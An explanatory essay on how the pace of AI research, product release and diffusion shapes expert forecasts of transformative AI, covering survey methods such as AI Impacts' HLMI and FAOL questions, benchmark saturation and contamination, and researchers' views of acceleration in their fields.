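# How the speed of AI research and product releases shapes expert forecasts of transformative change

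## What experts are forecasting, and the four speeds they can observe

For more than fifteen years, researchers have been asking specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) when machines will match or overtake people at work. The answers bear on how long governments, firms and workers have to prepare. Most respondents are practitioners, who build, study or deploy AI systems for a living. They see research problems get solved, the techniques appear in products and the products spread, and many of them judge from this how soon AI will transform society. Whether that inference is sound depends on what they are forecasting and what they have seen moving fast.

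A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, usually given as a date with a probability, such as "a 50% chance by 2047". An update is a change a forecaster makes to a timeline in response to new evidence.

### Four speeds

"AI is moving fast" can refer to at least four speeds. The first is the speed of research, or how quickly researchers solve the problems they have set themselves. It is visible in the dates when systems reach human scores on a test, or when people stop working on a problem because nothing is left to do. The second is the speed of release, measured by the research-to-product lag, which is the time from a technique's first publication to its first use in a commercial product. The third is the speed of diffusion, or how quickly an available technology spreads among people or firms. Economists track it by counting users and measuring how much they use the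 technology. The fourth is the speed at which the economy and society change, which is visible in output, employment, wages and how institutions do their work.

Machine translation illustrates all of this. In 2014 several research groups, including ones at Google and the University of Montreal, published systems in which a neural network learned to translate sentences from examples of translated text. Google began moving its Translate service to the method in the autumn of 2016, so the research-to-product lag was about two years. Diffusion among private users then took almost no time, because millions of people already had Translate and got the new engine automatically. A publisher or court that pays human translators has to rearrange contracts, checking and liability before it can switch. The effects on translators' pay and on trade between countries that share no language have no launch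 date. Even the research milestone is less clear-cut than the 2014 date suggests, because the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) still included a question on when AI would translate most kinds of text about as well as a fluent bilingual with no training in translation.

So each speed can be high while the next is low. Researchers can solve a problem even if no firm wants to sell the solution, and a product can gain a vast number of users without changing total output much.

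### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

The best-known timelines come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, which surveys experts about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

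Those four words determine what the forecast dates refer to. If a machine could read every X-ray better than a radiologist and at lower cost, that task would count as done for HLMI even if no hospital had installed one. For the survey's shorter-range tasks, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. A respondent who follows the wording is therefore forecasting the speed of research, with a condition about cost, and not release, diffusion or social change. The HLMI question also has respondents assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so the date is conditional on no war or collapse stopping the work.

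Transformative change means change in the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Unlike HLMI, it requires use as well as capability, so HLMI could arrive in a year when most offices have barely changed. People are less likely to notice that transformation could also come first. HLMI requires a machine that can do every task, but a machine that did half of them, in wide use, might transform an economy decades before anyone built one that did the rest. The date of HLMI is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the date of transformation.

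Some forecasters predict AI's capabilities and its effects separately. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reported a similar separation among economists, technology workers and professional forecasters. They expected significant advances in capability by 2030, but expected economic growth at rates unseen since the Second World War only in the fastest scenarios.

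Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may not always separate what machines can do from what gets adopted. An occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in the latest round the even-chance date was 2042 for all tasks (HLMI) and 2098 for all occupations (FAOL), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. In earlier rounds the gap was more than sixty years. Nobody knows why the dates are so far apart. One difference besides the definitions is that, before respondents reach the FAOL question, they give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may make full automation feel further off. Grace,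 Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, raised the possibility that some people read FAOL as requiring adoption despite the instruction. This is still a guess, but if they are right, the FAOL date includes more time for adoption than the HLMI date does. That would explain why the FAOL date is later, though it could hardly account for half a century by itself.

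### Who makes the forecasts

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and AI Impacts' list of earlier rounds give the number of respondents as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 results. Since 2023, the venues have been five conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 15% of those invited that year responded, and that each participant was offered $50. In its invitation, AI Impacts describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this is deliberately vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk have no special reason to answer. The newest round has two weaknesses. The answers were more than eighteen months old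 when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because, as Portfolio notes, those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put new questions to more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists about once a month since June 2025. For comparison, it also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many questions concern the use of AI, such as the share of American working hours in which people will have help from generative AI. One asks almost directly about transformative change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median LEAP expert expects AI's impact by 2040 to be that of a "technology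 of the century", like electricity or the automobile. The experts gave a 32% chance to the next class up, which includes the industrial revolution. For some other scenarios, panelists predict what share of the panel will later say that the scenario fits best, so 23% would be a predicted vote share, not the probability of the scenario. The Institute's first report blurred this distinction, and the Institute corrected it after readers objected.

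Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, found limited evidence that this accuracy carries over to technical fields such as AI or to long-range forecasts. Metaculus is a website where anyone can register a forecast and revise it until the question closes. The site combines the forecasts into a running estimate, so its timelines can move within days of a product release, whereas survey estimates update only when the survey is run again.

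All of these include a small number of AI company staff, whose views otherwise come from interviews and public statements. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some at universities. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth, but the sample is too small to treat this difference as more than a lead for further research.

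### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates the date that newspapers quote from its surveys by combining respondents' forecasts. Half the respondents are given fixed probabilities and say in how many years they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half are given fixed years and say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person's answers provide three points, to which AI Impacts fits a gamma curve. The curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, with one number setting its shape and another setting how far it stretches in time. AI Impacts then takes the simple average of all the curves, year by year.

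Take two invented respondents, A and B, who both get fixed probabilities. B is the more cautious by a factor of four throughout.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 5 years | 15 years | 35 years |
| Respondent B | 20 years | 60 years | 140 years |
| Average of the two curves | about 7 years | about 28 years | about 107 years |

A gamma curve with a shape of 2 fits both forecasts closely. The probability that HLMI exists within *t* years is then 1 − (1 + *t*/θ)e^(−*t*/θ), where the stretch θ is about 9 years for A and about 36 years for B. At 28 years, A's curve is at 82% and B's is at 19%, so their average is almost exactly 50%. The combined forecast would therefore be reported as "28 years", a date that neither of them gave and both would dispute. It is also well short of 37.5 years, the average of their two even-chance dates. The early end of the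 combined curve comes nearly all from A, whose curve has reached 19% at 7 years while B's is below 2%, and the late end comes from B.

Averaging the dates themselves lets a few extreme answers distort the result. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw data from the 2023 survey. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median answer for an even chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few had entered enormous numbers.

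A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. It therefore distorts some people's answers, occasionally badly, although Adamczewski found that this hardly moves the aggregate. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean does move it, but he had very little confidence that either was the better choice. When he avoided the distortion, took the median, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, the even-chance date was 2073, compared with the published HLMI date of 2047 from the same survey. He would rather people quoted two points on the curve than a single year.

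The form of the question has an effect of similar size. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date combines both groups' answers because nobody knows which form is more accurate. A date from one of these surveys is a rough estimate, as AI Impacts says, and a difference of a few years between two surveys means little. Changes within one survey series are better evidence because the wording and method stay nearly the same from round to round.

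Taken literally, the HLMI question is about research, so only news about research or its costs should shift the answers. But respondents also see products being released and adopted. The 2023 round, in which the even-chance date came thirteen years closer, followed a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. That launch was a product release, a case of very quick diffusion, and a demonstration of what the technology could do, and a researcher who shortened a timeline that autumn could have been reacting to any of these. Readers add to the confusion when they take an HLMI date as the date of a transformed economy, because they are treating a forecast about research as a forecast about everything that comes after it. Which of the four speeds do experts respond to when they move their timelines, and which should they respond to?

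## When an AI research problem becomes obsolete

The speed of AI research is easiest to see when a problem becomes obsolete, meaning that people have stopped working on it. Someone may have solved it, or a more general method may have made it pointless. Systems may have reached the top score on the test for it while still lacking the ability the test was meant to measure. Or researchers may have discovered that the test was faulty. These cases look the same from outside, because a topic that filled conference sessions one year is missing the next, but they differ greatly as evidence of how far AI has come.

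### Four ways for a problem to disappear

Mathematics has the clearest standard for "solved". The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems that Paul Erdős posed, of which 652 are still open, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. When someone proves or disproves one of these conjectures, nobody needs to do it again. AI research has few problems that end so definitively. One is checkers, which Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved by computation in 2007 to be a draw if both sides play perfectly. Most of what AI researchers want machines to do, such as understand a story, has no definition that exact.

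More often, a general method bypasses the problem. In 2020 Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and tried it on his recent doctoral students' dissertation topics. He told Quanta Magazine (2025), in an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former language researchers, that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Nobody had finished those research programmes. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text in general, and a user could set it a new task in a few lines of plain English, so there was little reason to build a separate system for each task. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work on sentiment classification, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative emotion. He says the field now regards such questions as peripheral. A general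 model may solve a bypassed problem, or the problem may stop mattering, and few people check which because the answer would no longer merit a paper.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. This can happen well before systems have the ability that the benchmark stands for, as it did with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a test of understanding. The challenge uses pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why the test looked hard to cheat. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at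 random, and a rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time. Levesque also barred pairs that word association could settle. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than guessing. In 2019, researchers took large language models based on the transformer, a neural-network design Google had published two years earlier, and trained them further on similar pronoun problems. The best score on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May and 90.1% in November.

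Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, concluded that a system can solve Winograd schemas without being able to do commonsense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without making progress on understanding. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the outcome with that of the Turing test, which also had weaknesses that a program could exploit without human-level intelligence. A little separate evidence suggests that models' common sense lagged behind their scores. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, told Quanta that only about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge she got from GPT-3 was good, and GPT-3 was a later and far larger model than those that had beaten the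 schemas.

The fourth case is a faulty test. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, which until 2026 was a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report or request along with the project's code, and writes a change that must pass tests the model has not seen. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

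OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the report never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that nobody had requested. The audit's percentages imply about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of those were impossible, a model working only from the report and the code could have scored at most about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the maximum.

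The auditors also found signs that models had seen the answers. When they probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced human-written fixes or the exact wording of problems, presumably because the projects' public code was in their training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Overly strict tests therefore lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, both by unknown amounts. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. Its judgment may be biased because its own models compete on the benchmark, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

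OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Models could still score 80% partly because "broken" includes tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. Models probably did get better at coding in those eight months, but the 57-point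 rise is not a reliable measure of how much.

### How long benchmarks last

AI benchmarks were already saturating quickly before ChatGPT, though on easier problems than today's. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). A large fraction had quickly approached saturation, many had never been widely used, and gains tended to come in unforeseen bursts.

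The table compares the Winograd schemas with three newer benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines.

| Benchmark | Early score | Latest or near-ceiling score | Time from launch | What changed in between |
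|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | about 50%, the level of guessing (2016) | 90.1% (November 2019) | 9 years | The 2016 competition used different sentences |
| ARC-AGI-2 | a few percent (March 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 16 months at most | Spending per puzzle varies between systems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 |
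| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% on the Standard harness, 99.9% on the Provider Adapter (September 2026) | under 6 months, if the second figure counts | The Provider Adapter gives the model more memory of its own work |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved the ARC-AGI-2 score. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it only matched earlier top results, so the benchmark's true lifetime was a little shorter.

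Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 original problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, and a problem can take an expert weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro held the record with 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

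However, the problems changed between GPT-5.4 Pro and Astra. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems out of the original 50. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18. If all 18 were among the 31 problems that needed no repair, its score on those 31 was closer to 60% than 38%. Some of the apparent jump to 97.6% may therefore come from corrections to the test rather than from a better model. Even so, systems went from answering few of these problems to answering nearly all of them in little more than a year.

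ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a system solves small turn-based games, not just on how many it solves. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs twice as many moves as that person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize planned to stop a system once it had used five times the human number of moves, and a level solved at that limit still earns 4%. With that limit in force, the best launch model's score of 0.37% means that it solved hardly anything, not that it solved many levels inefficiently.

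Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. A dispute followed over the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and controls what it can remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, OpenAI got 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a smaller gain than the rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted general settings that any customer can switch on but ruled out harnesses designed around the benchmark. He had reason to exclude them, because an earlier Anthropic model,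 Opus 4.6, had scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-written harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies' models, and by that measure the benchmark still leaves room for improvement. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with its memory intact, and by that measure ARC-AGI-3 is saturated.

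### A field whose problems vanished

Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how to make computers handle human language, saw their research problems become obsolete earlier than most other researchers did. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that many projects stopped when Google released the language model BERT in 2018. ChatGPT had a wider effect. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that another team's results commonly end a single project, but that ChatGPT eliminated whole types of research.

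A leading conference in the field met about a week after the launch, and people there asked whether it would be the last one. Hugging Face dismissed some of its research team and assigned the rest, who had mostly chosen their own topics, to build large models or make them follow instructions. Doctoral students had less protection than their professors, and some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, saw people further into their dissertations abruptly change subjects because no intellectual work was left in the old ones. Nobody he knew quit, though some became cynical or slowed down. A journalist selected and edited these recollections, which were given more than two years later, and they may make the events sound more dramatic than they were.

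McCoy said that large parts of NLP became "no longer interesting — or no longer practical" for academics. Research stops being interesting when a model already does the job, and stops being practical when competing would take more computing power than a university can buy. Beltagy compared the largest models to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that physicists need to advance certain parts of their field. His institute had unusual resources and built an open model, but most academic groups could not. This matters for timelines because an academic who remembers 2022 as the year when everything got solved may be counting problems that had only become too expensive for universities to study.

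Some of the 19 did not think their subject was finished. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen was not worried, because she did not believe anyone had solved language. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India found new work in the models' shortcomings. Developers in India at first planned to run models in English and translate the results, but a math problem about sharing a key lime pie makes little sense to most Hindi speakers, even when translated well. In late 2023 Choi showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did badly once the numbers had three or four digits. People who did no experiments themselves responded with emotional objections.

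The upheaval had some precedent. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers of varying seniority and specialism. The interviewees described cycles in the field's history as well as unprecedented shifts, including changes in software infrastructure and in how researchers use benchmarks.

### What a short lifetime proves

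How long a benchmark lasts depends partly on how hard its designers make it. They look for problems that current systems fail and better ones might solve, because a test that every model passes, or that none will pass for decades, is no use for comparing them. ARC Prize says it designs each generation of puzzles to go beyond the last as the best systems improve. So a benchmark solved within six months may have been only slightly too hard for the systems available at its release. The Winograd schemas lasted nine years after Levesque proposed them, but less than two after the first result above chance, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* places in 2018. Language technology had improved a good deal before then, but scores on the schemas had not risen above chance.

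Leaked answers are another possible explanation, and FrontierMath allows an unusually direct check. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems. The difference is not statistically significant, and a set this small could hide a modest leak, but the result makes leakage an unlikely explanation for most of that model's score.

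A developer can also prepare for a known type of test without seeing its questions. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that training on similar puzzles may have contributed to its large gain on that benchmark. Results from Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, give this some support. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of one genre, though he cannot see what data Anthropic used.

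Something similar may have happened across whole rankings. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its overall index of model ability to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, though the models themselves had not changed. Their developers may have prepared for the old tasks, or the new ones may suit expensive American models, as the article suggests.

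These objections explain only some of the speed. The strongest evidence against them is that models have also quickly solved new and private problems. Astra got its ARC-AGI-3 scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish, and practice with the format does not teach a model the rules of a game it has not seen. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved more than half of the 20 problems that its makers could not have seen. Skeptical estimates have also become outdated. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI pooled the results of many runs on the easier tiers, 32 by GPT-5 and the rest mostly by other models, and concluded in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that a large part of the problems were beyond the systems of the time. The estimate may well have been right about those models, but about a year later a new model had solved nearly every problem in the hardest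 tier.

How models solve problems matters as well as how many they solve. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, accepted the models' answers as valid but noted that they relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A computer may need only an afternoon of calculation to solve a problem that would take a mathematician weeks of theory. Similarly, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles as proof of human-level general intelligence, because their closed and predictable games leave out the open-endedness of the real world.

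Forecasting by counting solved problems also exaggerates the evidence if the problems are treated as independent. A researcher who saw a dozen topics become obsolete in December 2022 might take them for a dozen signs of progress, when one product had made them all obsolete. Sam Bowman, who used to check the submissions to a leading language benchmark, told Quanta Magazine that the record-breaking entries were increasingly old or simple ideas at a larger scale. However, HLMI requires machines that can do every task, and one method that solves a dozen problems is better evidence for that than a dozen special-purpose programs would be. This is probably the best reason for a researcher to have shortened a timeline after GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and it depends on how general the method was, with hardly any weight on how quickly any one benchmark was beaten.

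Benchmark lifetimes also cannot show when HLMI will arrive, because nobody knows how many more benchmarks AI systems will have to master first. Researchers add new ones as systems master the old ones. A common scale would help, and METR's time horizons are an attempt at one, rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

Epoch AI's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), gives AI systems 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Astra solved two of them (3%). This design avoids much of what went wrong with other tests, since no solution could have leaked before anyone had found one, and the checking leaves little to a grader's judgement. But scores still depend on how hard the chosen problems are.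 Bloom picked the 68 partly because they were hard, from a list that by then contained only problems that both mathematicians and earlier AI systems had failed to solve. A low first score was therefore to be expected, and it is no more a sign that progress has stalled than the 5% on Tier 4 was in July 2025.

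## How researchers judge the speed of their own field

Researchers who forecast HLMI can also draw on their own careers. Someone who has spent eight years on speech recognition, for example, has seen how much the systems improved in that time. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, and whether it progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time there.

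Most respondents say AI progress was faster in the second half of their careers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 67% chose the second half and 10% the first in 2016, although a table at the back of the paper gives 65% and 11%. Grace and colleagues report 56% and 18% for 2022, and 60% and 17% for 2023. The remaining respondents thought the two halves were about equal. Grace and colleagues conclude only that AI progress seems to have accelerated over the respondents' careers, which does not imply that the field is getting close to its goal.

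### Why "faster" is the answer in any decade

Suppose the rate of progress in a field doubles every *d* years. Each moment in the second half of a *T*-year career comes *T*/2 years after a matching moment in the first half, when progress was slower by a factor of 2^(*T*/(2*d*)). The second half therefore contains that many times as much progress as the first. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career. If the rate of progress doubled every three years, that person saw 2^(6/6) = 2 times as much progress in the second half as in the first.

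The formula includes only the length of the career and the doubling time, so it doesn't account for the goal. If the doubling time were the same, someone who worked on AI from 1970 to 1976 would have given the same answer as someone who worked on it from 2010 to 2016, even though the field was forty years less advanced in the earlier period.

Getting a date from the answer also requires knowing how much of the distance to human level the researcher's career had covered. Three researchers who had each spent six years in a field where the rate of progress doubles every three years would all truthfully say that the second half was faster. If those six years covered half the distance, the rest will take about two and a half years. If they covered 1%, it will take about 19 years, and if they covered 0.01%, about 39.

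The answer does not establish that progress has been doubling, either. Respondents could not say how much faster the second half was, so a slight increase and a tenfold one look the same. A single breakthrough in the second half would also produce this answer, even if the field moved at the same steady pace before and after it. This could easily happen when careers are short. Grace and colleagues give the median time in an area as five years in 2023, so each half lasted two and a half years. For someone who had started in October 2018, GPT-3 came out in the first half, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the second.

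Changes in these answers have not matched changes in timelines. The share choosing the second half fell by 11 points between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly changed. In 2023 the share rose by only 4 points, although the date moved thirteen years closer. Respondents in 2023 may have felt a much sharper acceleration than those in 2022, but these percentages cannot show whether they did.

Whether an acceleration will last depends on what caused it. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs, such as funding, researchers' effort and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed AI the most, though they considered all five inputs important. If they are right, the speed they remember came partly from cheaper chips and larger budgets, and it will continue only as long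 as those trends do or something replaces them. Opinions varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

### Hanson's question about distance

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed asking researchers how far their field had come in the past twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. Hanson had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. When he went back to a conference on probability in AI in 2012, he guessed that his own area had come 5–10% of the way in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others there who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the question to senior researchers he met at workshops and talks.

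Most of them also said 5–10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. Aaron Dollar, who worked on robotic grasping, said less than 1%, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as fitting a school's classes into its rooms, were already better than people twenty years earlier.

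An answer that the field has covered 10% of the distance to human level in 20 years can imply very different dates. At a constant rate, the remaining distance would take another 180 years. If the rate instead doubles every ten years, and the first decade produced one unit of progress, the second produced two. Those three units are 10% of the distance, so the whole distance is 30 units. The next three decades would add 4, 8 and 16 units, bringing the total to 31, so the field would reach human level in just under 30 more years.

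The same calculation for other answers, and for a slower acceleration, gives these figures for the years remaining:

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant rate | Rate doubles every 20 years | Rate doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 20 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 |

At a constant rate of progress, answers of 20% and 1% imply dates 1,900 years apart. If the rate doubles every ten years, the dates are 42 years apart. So if progress keeps accelerating, an expert can be wrong about the distance by a factor of twenty and wrong about the date by only a few decades. Hanson's inference that AI had at least a century to go "at current rates of progress" therefore depends heavily on that condition.

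His respondents' impression that their fields were not accelerating only weakly supports the condition. If the pace of progress doubles every twenty years, the second decade contains about 1.4 times as much progress as the first. A person looking back over a career could easily miss that difference and report a steady pace. Yet for an answer of 10%, such a doubling cuts the remaining time from 180 years to 49.

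That impression did not last either. An early tally, AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, lists only one person who had noticed an acceleration, in the slowest-moving subfield. By 2017, four people had reported an acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown, while six had no recorded answer. The three newest reports of acceleration, from 2015 and 2016, came from the data specialist David Kelley, Henry Kautz (on language) and Jeff Legault (on robotics). Each said the acceleration had begun within the previous five years.

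In April 2016 Kautz told Hanson that language research had come 10% of the way in twenty years and had noticeably accelerated in the last five. His remark about acceleration turned out to be a better guide to later events than his percentage. At a constant rate, the field would have been about 13% of the way along when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of language researchers who saw whole lines of work disappear that winter, even if nobody had "solved" language.

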